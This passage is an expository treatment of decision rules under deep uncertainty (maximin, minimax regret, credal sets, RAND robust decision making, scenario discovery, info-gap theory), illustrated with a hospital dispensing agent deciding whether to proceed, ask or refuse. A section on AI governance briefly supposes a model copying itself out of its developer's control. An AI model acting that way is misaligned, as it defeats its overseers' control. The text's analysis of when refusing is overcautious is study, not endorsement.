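| Refuse | −2 | 12 | 2 | 0 | 12 |

Maximin selects refusing because its worst payoff is −2, while minimax regret selects asking because its largest regret is 3. Manski notes that the two rules are equivalent only in special cases, particularly when the best achievable payoff is the same in every state. Here the best achievable payoff ranges from 10 to −2, and refusing has a regret of 12 in a routine installation.

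Asking has a regret of 3 in every state because the engineer always reveals the truth, so the agent loses only the penalty for asking. The result is fragile because it depends on that assumption. An engineer who doesn't know about the copying process might say the installation is routine. The agent would then proceed and score −1,003, for a regret of 1,001. If the table includes that possibility, minimax regret selects refusing.

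### When the table omits a state

Neither rule uses probabilities, but both still need a list of states, so they do not escape the problem with the agent's 0.95. If we remove the unlisted mechanism from the table, the worst payoffs become −40 for proceeding, 0 for the staged trial, −3 for asking and −2 for refusing. Maximin considers only the worst listed case, so it now selects the staged trial, which loses 30 points if the missing mechanism is present.

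Minimax regret still selects asking, but by 1 point instead of 9. The largest regrets are now 40 for proceeding, 4 for the staged trial, 3 for asking and 12 for refusing. If asking lost 5 points instead of 3, its regret would be 5 in every state. Omitting the missing state from the table would then change the choice from asking to the staged trial.

Manski advises judging a decision based on a model by how it performs across every state one considers feasible, including those outside the model. A designer can partly do this by testing an agent on installations with hidden mechanisms that the agent's model leaves out. The agent can't do the same for itself when it chooses, because it would first have to think of the mechanisms.

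### Credal sets

An agent might have a range of probabilities for each state, rather than a single probability or none. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest adding a level for this to the scale, between statistical and scenario uncertainty. Such a range is usually represented by a credal set, a set of probability distributions that someone treats as all compatible with the evidence. The set is normally convex, meaning that any weighted average of two distributions in it is also in it. All the distributions cover the same states, so a credal set over the two listed states still doesn't include anything about dose limits.

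Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares several rules for choosing with a credal set, including these:

- Maximin expected value finds the lowest expected value of each option across the set, then selects the option for which this is highest.
- E-admissibility keeps every option that has the highest expected value under at least one distribution in the set.
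- Maximality rejects an option only if some single rival has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set.

Suppose the dispensing agent adds the unlisted mechanism as a catch-all state and can only place its probability p between 0 and 10%, while the odds between the other two states stay at 19 to 1. Each option's expected value reaches its minimum at p = 10%. These minimums are about −93 for proceeding, 2.1 for the staged trial, 5.4 for asking and −2 for refusing, so maximin expected value selects asking. E-admissibility keeps proceeding and asking, since each is best for part of the range. Maximality keeps the same two, since asking beats the staged trial and refusing throughout the range.

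Under maximin expected value, the agent's choice here depends only on the upper end of the probability range. The choice changes when that upper end crosses the same thresholds as before, about 0.1% and 74%. If the set instead contains every possible distribution over the three states, the rule becomes ordinary maximin, and the agent refuses.

The same rule can explain Ellsberg's bets. If the chance of black in the unknown urn could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, a bet on either colour from that urn has a lowest expected payoff of $30, compared with $50 from the known urn.

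Troffaes uses a coin to show that the rules can come apart. The chance of heads lies between 28% and 70%. Four of the six options in the example are enough to see the difference, with letters added here for convenience:

| Option | Payoff on heads | Payoff on tails | Lowest expected value | Best when the chance of heads is |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | above 67% |
| B | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | below 40% |
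| C | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | between 40% and 67% |
| D | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | never |

Maximin expected value selects D, which has the same payoff whatever happens. E-admissibility keeps A, B and C but rejects D, because D is not the best option at any probability of heads. Maximality keeps all four, because each of the other options has a lower expected value than D at some probability in the range. Cautious actions often resemble D. They can be reasonable because they do tolerably well across the whole range, even though they are not the best choice under any single probability estimate.

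### The charge of pessimism

According to Manski, Leonard Savage called maximin "ultrapessimistic" in 1951 and objected that it can lead someone to ignore any amount of relevant evidence. In the hospital, neither a million safe updates nor raising the payoff for a routine update from 10 points to 10,000 would change maximin's choice as long as the unlisted mechanism stayed in the table. By refusing instead of asking, the agent does 3 points better in the worst state but 9 points worse if the installation is routine.

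The statistician Abraham Wald defended the rule as generally reasonable when a prior distribution doesn't exist or the experimenter doesn't know it. This defence is weak here because the agent knows that most installations are routine.

A less pessimistic rule also gives some weight to the best outcome. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) traces it to notes the economist Leonid Hurwicz published in 1951. Each action's score is α times its best payoff plus 1 − α times its worst, where α is between 0 and 1. Asking scores 7α − 5(1 − α), which is higher than the −2 for refusing when α is above 0.25. Asking also scores higher than proceeding until α reaches about 0.997. Moderate optimism is therefore enough to stop the agent from refusing, but the designer has to choose α because evidence about installations does not determine it.

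Maximin expected value answers Savage's objection more directly. A long record of safe updates can justify lowering the upper limit on p, and once that limit falls below about 0.1%, the rule selects proceeding. But the rule still gives full influence to the most pessimistic distribution in the set, however weak the support for it. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) develops a regret rule that gives each distribution its own weight.

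Manski prefers minimax regret to maximin partly because it makes better use of data. In common kinds of clinical trial with balanced groups, minimax regret roughly amounts to choosing the treatment with the best average result, while maximin makes no use of the results. But Manski cites 2009 work by Jörg Stoye showing that minimax regret also makes no use of trial data when patients differ in a continuously varying characteristic and the state space puts no limit on how the response to treatment varies with it. An agent that believed every installation might behave differently would have similar difficulty learning from past updates.

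### Irrelevant alternatives

In 1954 the statistician Herman Chernoff objected that minimax regret violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that removing an option the agent would not have chosen does not change its choice. Maximin expected value satisfies this condition because, as *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) explains, adding or removing actions does not change the relative order of the rest. Regret compares each action with the best one available, so removing an action can change every other action's score.

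In the two-state version of the hospital table, minimax regret selects asking, which has a largest regret of 3, compared with 4 for the staged trial. Now suppose the hospital forbids full updates unless the engineer approves them first, so the agent can still ask and then proceed but can no longer proceed at once. The best available payoff in the routine state falls from 10 to 7, which reduces the staged trial's largest regret to 1. Asking still has a largest regret of 3. Minimax regret now selects the staged trial, so a policy meant to involve the engineer leads the agent to stop asking.

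Adding an option can cause larger changes. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that any decision that is best in some scenario can become the minimax-regret choice if someone adds another option with suitable outcomes. In the three-state table, proceeding is best in the routine state. Suppose we add a shortcut that scores 1,100 points if the installation is routine, 0 with the documented fault and −2,000 under the unlisted mechanism. The largest regret is now 1,090 for proceeding, 1,093 for asking and 1,998 for the shortcut. The staged trial and refusing are slightly worse than asking. Minimax regret therefore selects proceeding, although nothing about proceeding has changed. This could be a weakness in an agent that draws up its own list of options or takes suggestions from documents it reads.

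Manski replies that a rule should be judged by its effect on welfare, and that violating the condition is not a fault in itself. When minimax regret selects a single action, no other action does at least as well in every state and better in some. In the example of the hospital's new policy, the staged trial passes this test because it does better than asking when the documented fault is present. Amartya Sen argued more broadly in 1993 that such conditions are not a sound basis for judging a rule without considering the context of the decision.

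*Maximin Safety* (2015) narrows the problem further by noting that adding an option that is never strictly the best in any state does not change what minimax regret selects. The shortcut above changes the choice only because it would be by far the best action in a routine installation. If the agent could really take it, more than a thousand points would be at stake in that state, and the change would be less strange. A designer should therefore include only options the agent could take. That would rule out invented shortcuts, but the agent would still stop asking under the hospital's new policy.

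Switching to another rule would not remove every such problem. *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion* (Nordbrock, 1974) lists eight properties that a rule for statistical decisions should have, and notes that no commonly used rule has all of them.

### Indecision

E-admissibility and maximality avoid relying on one pessimistic distribution, but they often fail to select a single response. With p between 0 and 10%, both rules permit either proceeding or asking, even though these have very different consequences under the unlisted mechanism. If the agent knows so little that its credal set contains every distribution over the three states, all four responses are E-admissible.

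Troffaes considers it an advantage that the list of permitted options shrinks as beliefs become more definite. Maximin expected value usually selects a single option even in complete ignorance, which can make a poorly supported choice look settled. When several options remain, the agent can see that the evidence does not settle the choice, and could treat this as a reason to look for more. But looking for more evidence takes time and resources, so the agent must compare it with the other options.

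The agent could also break the tie with a second rule, choosing the E-admissible option with the highest worst-case expected value. In the hospital example, it would ask. In the coin example, it would choose C instead of D, giving up 0.07 points of worst-case expected value to avoid an option that is not best under any distribution. This seems a sensible compromise for an agent that has to act, although it would sometimes rule out a cautious action that a designer would want to keep.

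Agents also choose in sequence, and under rules such as maximin expected value, a plan that looks best at the start may no longer look best once new information arrives. Troffaes cites Teddy Seidenfeld's argument against using maximin expected value in sequential problems. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) gives axioms for a version of minimax regret in which the plan and the later choices agree. The dispensing agent would need this consistency, because asking the engineer is of little use if the agent will refuse whatever the answer is.

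## Robust decision making and scenario discovery

The decision rules in the previous section all start from a finished table of actions and states. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, points out that decision theorists usually begin there and give little advice on how to construct the table. Analysts who help governments plan for droughts or climate change put much of their effort into that earlier stage. One of their main methods is robust decision making, which researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organization, developed around 2000. The analysts test a proposed policy in a computer model under many different assumptions and look for those under which it fails.

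The method grew out of a dispute at RAND over combat models. In 1982, while a British task force was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics challenged colleagues who championed the models to predict how the war would go. The colleagues declined, saying the models gave insight, not predictions, and the sceptics wondered what use that insight was. Steven Bankes answered in 1993 that even when nobody can validate a model and it may be useless for forecasting, analysts can run it many times to learn which assumptions would favour one choice over another.

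### The RAND method

An analysis usually goes through these steps, often more than once:

1. Frame the choice by listing the goals, the available actions and the uncertain factors that the decision-maker does not control.
2. Build a simulator that calculates how well each action meets the goals, given values for those factors.
3. Sample many futures, where a future is one complete set of values for the uncertain factors.
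4. Score each candidate policy in each future, by its payoff or its regret.
5. Find out which conditions the failures have in common.
6. Revise the policies, often by adding a warning sign to watch for and an action to take if it appears, and run the simulations again.

A policy here is a rule for what to do in different circumstances. For the dispensing agent, one policy might be to update every cabinet if the probability of a routine installation exceeds 90%, and otherwise to ask the engineer. A future would be one simulated hospital, with its own software, staff and faults. The developer would do the analysis before releasing the agent, because the agent wouldn't have time to build a simulator while the pharmacist waits.

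Analysts sample varied futures without claiming that each is equally likely, so people who disagree about the probabilities can examine the same results. This also causes a philosophical problem when someone counts the futures in which a policy succeeds.

### Carbon taxes and subsidies

*Carrots and sticks for new technology* (Robalino and Lempert, 2000) used an early version of the method to study whether governments should combine a carbon tax with subsidies for low-emission energy. Economists generally consider the tax more efficient unless markets fail. One such failure is that people who try a new technology early teach others about it and get nothing in return.

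In their simulator, each producer chooses among energy technologies with high, medium or low emissions. Producers differ in how they weigh cost against performance. They learn about a new technology by asking others who have used it, and its price can fall as more producers adopt it.

The model has more than 40 parameters, and good estimates did not exist for many of them. Robalino and Lempert looked for combinations of values that reproduced the energy market and emissions of 1995 and did not let a new technology grow from 1% to 50% of the market in under 20 years. They found 1,611. Although all fit the same data, the yearly carbon emissions they projected for the 21st century ranged from about 1 billion tons to more than 30 billion. Something similar may be true of the dispensing model, because many different mechanisms could be compatible with its good record on past installations.

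They compared three policies: a tax, a subsidy, and both together. The tax started at $100 per ton of carbon and rose by 5% a year, but fell back to $100 if the world economy stopped growing. The subsidy paid 40% of the cost of low-emission technology. It ended once that technology had half the market, or after 15 years if its share was still below a fifth. Each policy therefore included rules for when to change it, as a staged software update includes a rule for when to roll back.

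Robalino and Lempert scored each policy by its regret, which is how far the present value of economic output from 1995 to 2045 fell short of that under the best of the three policies in the same future. Comparing the policies across every parameter at once would have taken too long and given results too complicated to interpret, so they first used the 1,611 combinations to find which parameters most affected whether low-emission technology would hold more than a fifth of the market in 2045. They chose four: how far prices fell with use, how much producers learned from one another, how much they disliked risk, and how widely their preferences varied. The researchers then added the damage from climate change and scored the policies on a grid of values for these five parameters, with the others held at their averages.

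The tax alone did best when producers were alike, learned little from one another and gained little from falling prices. The combined policy did best when producers differed more and the effects of learning and falling prices were larger. The subsidy alone was never a viable response. Differences among producers mattered because some were already inclined to try the new technology, and a subsidy could persuade them to adopt it.

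Robalino and Lempert then calculated that the odds of these market effects would have to be at least about 1 to 2, a probability of one third, for a government to prefer the combined policy. A government that is sure the probability is well above a third can therefore choose the combined policy, even if it can't say whether the probability is 50% or 90%. The one-in-a-thousand threshold for the dispensing agent's catch-all works the same way.

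In the last step, Robalino and Lempert searched about 5,000 points across the full range of parameters for cases in which the tax alone beat the combined policy. They found new cases when producers did not learn from one another, when producers learned little and had identical preferences, and when energy costs had no effect on economic growth. At some other points, the results varied too much by chance to show which policy was better. They acknowledge that such a search cannot rule out other counterexamples. The search was also confined to their own model, and they call the model's account of how producers learn "almost certainly a poor representation" of real networks.

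### Defining states by where a policy fails

Robalino and Lempert used regressions and graphs to find the important parameters. In later studies, RAND researchers used algorithms for this step, which they call scenario discovery. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) describes it as a quantitative method that defines a scenario as a set of future states in which a proposed policy fails to meet its goals. In traditional scenario planning, people write a few stories about the future, and their choice of stories can be arbitrary. *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* (Bryant, 2009) presents software for scenario discovery and explains that decision-makers can prepare hedges if they know the conditions for failure.

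Helgeson illustrates how this changes a decision table with a simplified example about Boston's water supply from Brown and colleagues. The goal is at least a 95% chance of meeting demand in full in any given year. Brown and colleagues worked backwards from this goal to find the combinations of rainfall and temperature under which the existing reservoirs would miss it. The table then has only two states, which Helgeson labels "Too Dry" and "Wet Enough", and climate scientists need to estimate probabilities only for those.

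This simple division loses detail, since "Too Dry" includes everything from a slight shortfall to a severe one. It may also be wrong for other policies, because a larger reservoir would fail under different conditions. Similarly, the states worth distinguishing for an agent depend on what it is about to do. A background process that only reads the database may be irrelevant to an agent writing a report but very important to one changing the format of the tables.

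### Peeling a box

The most common algorithm for scenario discovery is the patient rule induction method, which Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. It looks for a set of ranges for a few of the uncertain factors, called a box, in which failures are concentrated.

Suppose the vendor of the dispensing software plans to release an assistant that answers pharmacists' questions about updates. The proposed policy is to answer whenever the assistant's confidence is above 90%. The developer simulates 1,000 deployments in different hospitals, varying the age of the manual (up to 5 years), the share of database changes made by other programs (up to 60%), the share of tables with non-standard names (from none to all), and several other factors. A deployment fails if the assistant gives more than a set number of wrong answers in a year, and 120 of the 1,000 fail. These figures are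 hypothetical.

The algorithm begins with a box containing all 1,000 deployments. It tries cutting a thin slice, often 5% of the cases, from the low end and the high end of each factor. It makes the cut that leaves the box with the highest share of failures, then repeats the process on the remaining cases.

Here the first slice contains 50 deployments. Suppose that none of the 50 deployments with the newest manuals fail, and that 2 of the 50 whose databases other programs change least do fail. Removing the first group would raise the share of failures from 12.0% (120 of 1,000) to 12.6% (120 of 950), while removing the second would raise it to 12.4% (118 of 950). If no other slice does better, the algorithm removes the deployments with the newest manuals. The method is "patient" because it takes thin slices, which limits the harm from any one bad cut.

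In 2010, Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert proposed judging a box by its coverage, its density and how easily people can interpret it. Coverage and density are simple fractions:

coverage = failures in the box / all failures

density = failures in the box / all cases in the box.

OSeMOSYS-RDM's *PRIM Analysis*, the documentation for a tool that applies the method to energy planning, defines coverage and density the same way. Machine learning researchers call them recall and precision. A box is easier to interpret if it restricts only a few factors.

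As the algorithm peels away slices, density usually rises and coverage falls. These are some of the boxes it might produce for the assistant:

| Conditions that define the box | Deployments | Failures | Coverage | Density |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1,000 | 120 | 100% | 12% |
| Manual over 3.5 years old | 300 | 105 | 88% | 35% |
| As above, and other programs make over 40% of changes | 100 | 80 | 67% | 80% |
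| As above, and over 60% of tables have non-standard names | 40 | 36 | 30% | 90% |

The developer chooses one of these boxes, because the algorithm does not determine how much coverage to give up for density. The box with 100 deployments looks like the best compromise. Adding the condition on table names would raise the density by 10 points but leave out 44 of the 80 failures. The developer can also run the algorithm again on the other 900 deployments to see whether a second box contains many of the 40 failures outside the first box.

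Kwakkel and Cunningham (2016), in *Improving scenario discovery by bagging random boxes*, warn that an algorithm that always makes the best immediate cut can get stuck. Suppose the assistant fails whenever the manual and the software come from different periods, whichever is older. If the sample is balanced, every slice of old or new manuals contains about the same share of failures, so chance decides the first cut. The algorithm may then draw a box around one kind of mismatch and miss the other. Their remedy is bagging, which means running an algorithm on many random resamples of the data and combining the results.

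Boxes also fit some problems badly. In the Boston example, the line between failure and success is diagonal, because more rain can make up for higher temperatures. A box has sides parallel to the axes, so it must leave out part of the failure region or include some successes. Analysts can rotate the axes first, but each condition then combines several factors, which makes it harder to explain to people and harder for an agent to check.

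The algorithm also chooses its cuts to fit one sample of simulations, so the developer should test the finished box on a fresh set, where its density will probably be somewhat lower than 80%.

### Turning the box into a trigger

The box gives the developer a rule for abstaining. If the manual is over 3.5 years old and other programs make over 40% of the changes, the assistant asks the hospital's engineer instead of answering, or refuses if nobody suitable is available.

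This rule uses facts about the hospital that are associated with mistakes in the simulations, rather than the assistant's confidence. Under the original policy, the assistant answered only when it was more than 90% confident, and 120 deployments still failed. A confidence threshold would have to be much higher to prevent those mistakes, and might then block many good answers.

The assistant would hold back in 100 of the 1,000 deployments, including 20 that would have gone well. Suppose for simplicity that consulting the engineer always prevents a failure. Asking inside the box is then worthwhile if it loses less than 80% of what a failure loses. This is Chow's rule with the density of the box in place of the probability of error. In the other 900 deployments, only 40 fail, so the threshold there is 4.4%. The trigger therefore makes sense if asking loses between 4.4% and 80% of what a failure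 loses. However, this calculation treats the simulated frequencies as probabilities, which the RAND method does not justify.

The assistant must also be able to check the conditions. The manual is dated, but the assistant needs the database log to measure how many changes come from other programs. Without access to the log, it could use the manual's age alone, but it would then abstain in 300 deployments, including 195 that would have gone well. The analysis at least shows that the log is worth checking before answering.

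The developer then simulates the revised policy, this time with engineers who sometimes make mistakes. If 10 of the 100 deployments in the box still fail, total failures fall from 120 to 50. The developer next looks for what those 50 have in common, and might find that the engineer was usually new to the hospital. A sensible revision would then be to run a staged trial whenever the engineer is new.

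### Mechanisms outside the simulator

Scenario discovery can find unexpected combinations of the factors that the developer put into the simulator, but not a factor that the developer left out. None of the 1,000 simulated hospitals has a background process that copies dose limits to the drug cabinets, so none of the simulated failures happen for that reason, and running a million more simulations would not change that.

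The trigger might still stop the assistant at the hospital with the hidden process. If the process writes to the database often enough, it counts towards the 40%, and if the manual is also old, the assistant will ask. A process that only reads from the database does not count. The trigger therefore protects against an unmodelled mechanism only if that mechanism happens to affect something the trigger measures.

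Participants in an analysis can sometimes supply what the simulator lacks. As Mogensen and Thorstad report, Lempert, Popper and Bankes acknowledged in 2003 that nobody can know in advance everything that will matter to a decision. Analysts therefore encourage participants to suggest new futures and new policies between rounds. A hospital engineer who saw the list of simulated factors might well ask why it left out programs that depend on the format of the tables.

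Real failures can also reveal problems with the simulator. Simulated deployments outside the box fail 4.4% of the time. If real deployments outside the box failed 20% of the time, the developer would have good reason to think that the simulator was missing something or that its factors took unrealistic values.

Mogensen and Thorstad also consider whether unawareness could justify a preference for robust policies, on the grounds that a policy that does acceptably across many known futures is more likely to avoid catastrophe in unknown ones. They are unsure whether they would endorse this argument, and found no clear evidence that the method's developers rely on it. The argument seems fairly plausible for a staged trial with a saved copy of the database, which limits the damage from many kinds of software fault. But restoring the saved copy would not undo a wrong dose, even if it had corrected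 many simulated faults.

### Robust satisficing

The RAND method often leaves people to weigh the trade-offs and make the final choice, but an AI agent needs a rule for choosing. Researchers in this field most often recommend robust satisficing, which means preferring the option that stays good enough across the widest range of possibilities. Info-gap theory applies a similar idea to possibilities at increasing distances from a best estimate, while the RAND method usually considers a wide set of futures without starting from a particular one.

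With N futures and a threshold t for what counts as good enough, the robustness of an action a is

R(a) = (number of futures in which a scores at least t) / N,

and the rule selects the action with the highest R. If the three states in the original hospital table count as three futures, the choice depends heavily on t. The numbers below show in how many states each response is good enough:

| Threshold | Proceed | Staged trial | Ask | Refuse | Choice |
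|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0 points | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Staged trial |
| −2 points | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Refuse |
| −5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | Ask or refuse |

Mogensen and Thorstad found no details in the RAND literature on how to set the threshold, and presume that decision-makers choose their own. They also suggest that robust satisficing could be only a necessary condition for a rational choice, with other considerations breaking ties between options that meet it equally well. At a threshold of −5, for example, the agent could ask rather than refuse, because most installations are routine and asking does better in those.

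The rule also doesn't account for how badly an option fails. At a threshold of 0, it selects the staged trial, which loses 30 points under the unlisted mechanism, and it would still select the trial if the loss were 30,000. An agent using this rule would need a separate limit on the worst acceptable loss, or several thresholds.

The rule can also count the probability distributions, rather than the futures, under which an option is good enough. In the credal set from the previous section, the probability p of the unlisted mechanism lies between 0 and 10%. Suppose an option is good enough if its expected value is at least 5 points. Asking meets this standard at every p in the range. The staged trial meets it only when p is below about 2%, a fifth of the range, and proceeding only when p is below about 0.25%, a fortieth of the range. The rule therefore selects asking.

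Mogensen and Thorstad find this version attractive because it takes account of the whole set. They compare the set to a committee and object that E-admissibility and maximin expected value give one or two members too much power.

### Do counts hide a probability?

But "a fifth of the range" depends on how we measure the range. The calculation above treats equal intervals of p as equally important, which looks very much like assigning them equal probabilities. The rule's origin strengthens this suspicion, because its developers took inspiration from a criterion Martin Starr proposed in the 1960s, which explicitly uses a uniform probability over the possible distributions.

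If the measure is a probability, an old objection from Leonard Savage applies. Someone who gives each possible distribution a probability can average them into one. An agent that considers every p between 0 and 10% equally likely has an average p of 5%. At 5%, asking has an expected value of about 5.9 and proceeding about −42.9. The agent is back to maximizing expected value with a precise probability, although it used a credal set because its evidence did not support one.

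Mogensen and Thorstad reply that a probability measure applies to a set of possibilities, exactly one of which is true. But on one well-known view of imprecise belief, no member of the credal set is the true or correct distribution. The evidence is vague, so the right response to it is also vague, and the whole set represents that response. On this view, a measure of how much of the set supports an action is not a probability.

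They are unsure how persuasive this reply is. People may find the measure appealing only because they are implicitly treating it as a probability. Writers in the field also often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct distribution exists but nobody knows what it is. Anyone who thinks this can't use the reply.

Mogensen and Thorstad find the objection harder to answer when the rule counts futures, as RAND analyses more commonly do. Exactly one of the futures will happen, so the futures are a set of the kind to which probabilities apply. The mathematics is also the same. If an acceptable outcome has a utility of 1 and any other outcome a utility of 0, and each of N futures has a probability of 1/N, then the expected utility of an action is

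Σ<sub>j</sub> (1/N) · u(a, j) = (number of futures in which a is acceptable) / N = R(a).

Counting futures is therefore the same as maximizing expected utility with a uniform probability and an all-or-nothing utility. Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta noted this about their own robustness criterion in 1972.

This matters because the sample affects the choice of policy. Suppose the developer of the assistant compares the original policy with always asking the engineer. Always asking fails in 10 of the 100 deployments in the box, because the engineer is wrong, and in 135 of the other 900, because the delays are unacceptable. That makes 145 failures, compared with 120 for the original policy, so the original policy does better in this sample.

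But only 10% of the deployments are in the box, partly because the developer sampled manuals up to 5 years old. If the range had gone up to 10 years, about 22% would have been in the box. Assuming each policy's failure rates inside and outside the box stayed the same, the original policy would then fail in about 208 of 1,000 deployments and always asking in about 139. Always asking has fewer failures once more than about 13% of the deployments are in the box. The developer may not have meant the 5-year limit as an estimate of how common old manuals are.

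The objection therefore seems correct for counts of futures. It weakens scenario discovery much less, because the developer can learn that the assistant fails with old manuals and busy databases without deciding how common these conditions are. Coverage still depends on the sampling. If the developer simulated twice as many deployments outside the box, with the same failure rate, coverage would drop from 67% to 50%, while density would stay at 80%.

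Reporting the threshold at which the choice changes, as Robalino and Lempert did, avoids much of the problem. The developer could say that always asking is better if more than 13% of hospitals are like those in the box, then check sales records to see whether the share is that high. But a threshold can still depend on a hidden assumption. To draw their map of probabilities, Robalino and Lempert divided the probability of market effects evenly among five strengths of effect. Someone who expected the effects to be weak would presumably need a higher probability of them before preferring the combined policy.

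### Why satisfice?

An agent could also choose the option that is best in the most futures, or under the most probability distributions, as Starr's criterion does. This rule is robust without satisficing, so wanting robustness is not by itself a reason to settle for an option that is good enough.

RAND researchers sometimes compare their approach to the economist Herbert Simon's account of satisficing, in which a person looks through options one at a time and stops at the first acceptable one. This saves effort when searching takes a lot of work. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that this rationale can't justify robust satisficing as a rule for choice, because the rule compares options that are already available side by side.

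They find a better argument in voting theory. If each distribution in the set is a voter, Starr's criterion resembles plurality voting, where each voter names one favourite, and robust satisficing resembles approval voting, where each voter can approve any number of options. Plurality voting is vulnerable to vote-splitting. In their example, 60% of voters prefer a combined tax and subsidy and 40% prefer a tax alone, so the combined policy wins. If someone replaces the combined policy with two versions, one with a larger subsidy, its supporters may split evenly. The tax then wins with 40% against 30% for each version, although nobody has changed their mind about it. Approval voting largely avoids this because most people who approve of one version would also approve of the other.

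This matters in practice for AI agents because they can describe the same action in many ways. The dispensing agent might list one staged trial, or separate trials for the pharmacy, the emergency department and each ward. Under Starr's criterion, the longer list could split the support for a staged trial and lead the agent to update every cabinet at once. Under robust satisficing, adding other trials to the list doesn't reduce the approvals each trial receives.

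The argument works only if the threshold is fixed, such as a score of at least 0. RAND analysts often define "good enough" as low regret. Regret is measured against the best available option, so adding an option can change which of the others are acceptable, as with minimax regret in the previous section. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore reject thresholds based on regret. They add that an unavoidable catastrophe, such as a runaway greenhouse effect that made the Earth uninhabitable, would involve no regret but would hardly be satisfactory.

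Lempert, Popper and Bankes justified using regret by saying that decision-makers want strategies that won't look foolish in retrospect compared with the alternatives. This is a real concern for a public official, but it seems a weak reason for an agent to choose differently when someone adds an irrelevant option. Regret also has the advantage that it still favors the least bad option in a future where every option does badly. A fixed threshold counts them all as failures, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer one over another.

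Mogensen and Thorstad admit that their case is incomplete. Approval voting may be better than plurality voting, but other voting methods that don't need an approval threshold may be better than both. They consider this the strongest obstacle to justifying the combination of robustness and satisficing.

### Uses in AI

Most applications of robust decision making concern climate, water and energy. Lempert's *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2025) still presents it as a way to make better decisions about problems like climate change without better predictions. In AI, the method has so far mainly attracted people who work on governance.

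*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) recommends it for planning how companies and governments should respond when safety measures fail. The leading AI companies have policies with internal triggers that require stronger safeguards when a model shows a dangerous ability in testing. Mengesha argues that these policies concentrate on prevention and lack plans for harms that cross the usual categories. One example is a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but then fails to improve itself, leaving everyone unsure how serious the situation is.

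Mengesha proposes a public registry of responses to such scenarios. An independent panel would choose the scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had committed. The registry could then reveal gaps, such as two organizations each relying on the other to act first. Participants would not need to agree on the probability of each scenario.

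This proposal takes the stress tests and triggers from the RAND method but does not include a simulator or a database of scored futures. Mengesha also expects resistance, because the benefits of preparation would be spread widely while the burden would fall on the organizations that had to slow down or keep resources in reserve. If the triggers were poorly chosen, false alarms would create pressure to relax the standards, and missed warnings would let harm build up.

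Applying the method to an agent's own decisions to proceed, hedge, ask or refuse would require different work. Some of what is needed already exists, such as the simulated outcomes used to train the controller in *Agents' Last Doubt*. Scenario discovery could search data like these for conditions under which an abstention policy fails, if someone had varied and recorded features such as the age of the documentation or the number of other programs running.

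The resulting triggers would need testing in environments that the simulator's designers had not seen. The closest evidence on how people choose is *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017), in which participants who saw scenarios chose robust strategies more often than those who saw forecasts. That experiment did not test whether an agent with such triggers would stop at the right hospitals.

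## Info-gap decision theory

Unlike the RAND method, info-gap decision theory starts from a single best estimate and measures how wrong that estimate could be before an option stops being good enough. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, set out the general theory in a 2001 book. It grew out of earlier work on mechanical reliability, according to the Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision*. Researchers have since applied it to conservation, medicine and finance, but it has also attracted unusually fierce criticism.

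### Robustness and opportuneness

An info-gap analysis has three parts:

- A best estimate of the uncertain quantity.
- A family of nested sets U(h) around that estimate. The number h, called the horizon of uncertainty, controls their size. At h = 0 the set contains only the estimate, and each larger set contains all the smaller ones.
- A required level of performance, r<sub>c</sub>.

The analyst also needs a model that gives the performance R(a, u) of each action a for each value u of the uncertain quantity. The robustness of an action is the largest horizon at which the requirement still holds everywhere in the set:

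ĥ(a, r<sub>c</sub>) = max { h ≥ 0 : min<sub>u∈U(h)</sub> R(a, u) ≥ r<sub>c</sub> }.

The theory recommends the action with the highest robustness. It rules out any action that would miss the requirement even if the estimate were exactly right.

Errors in an estimate can also be favourable. The opportuneness function gives the smallest horizon at which some better result, r<sub>w</sub>, becomes possible:

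β̂(a, r<sub>w</sub>) = min { h ≥ 0 : max<sub>u∈U(h)</sub> R(a, u) ≥ r<sub>w</sub> }.

A low value is good here because it means that a small surprise would be enough. *Contaminant remediation decision analysis using information gap theory* (2011) calls the two levels the required and desired performance goals.

In the two-state version of the hospital example, the agent estimates a 5% probability of the documented fault, which gives proceeding an expected value of 7.5 points. That value would reach 8 points if the true probability were 4%, so the opportuneness of proceeding for 8 points is 0.01. Asking cannot reach 8 points, because it scores only 7 even when the installation is certain to be routine.

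In safety work, robustness usually matters more than opportuneness. Ben-Haim, in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, suggests using opportuneness to break ties between equally robust options. It can also justify changing the most robust design slightly, since this may barely reduce robustness while greatly improving the chance of benefiting from a good surprise.

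### A reversal at 6.49 points

Now add the unlisted mechanism to the agent's table as a third state, with probability p. The best estimate of p is zero, which is what the two-state model assumed. The horizon h allows p to take any value from 0 to h, and the odds between the other two states stay at 19 to 1. The expected values are:

- Proceed: 7.5 − 1007.5p
- Staged trial: 5.7 − 35.7p
- Ask: 6.5 − 11.5p
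- Refuse: −2

The first three fall as p rises, so the worst case in the set is p = h. To find the robustness of an action, set its expected value equal to the requirement and solve for p. If the hospital requires 5 points, asking has a robustness of (6.5 − 5)/11.5, or about 0.13. The other entries follow in the same way:

| Required expected value | Proceed | Staged trial | Ask | Refuse | Most robust |
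|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 7 | 0.0005 | fails | fails | fails | Proceed |
| 6 | 0.0015 | fails | 0.043 | fails | Ask |
| 5 | 0.0025 | 0.020 | 0.13 | fails | Ask |
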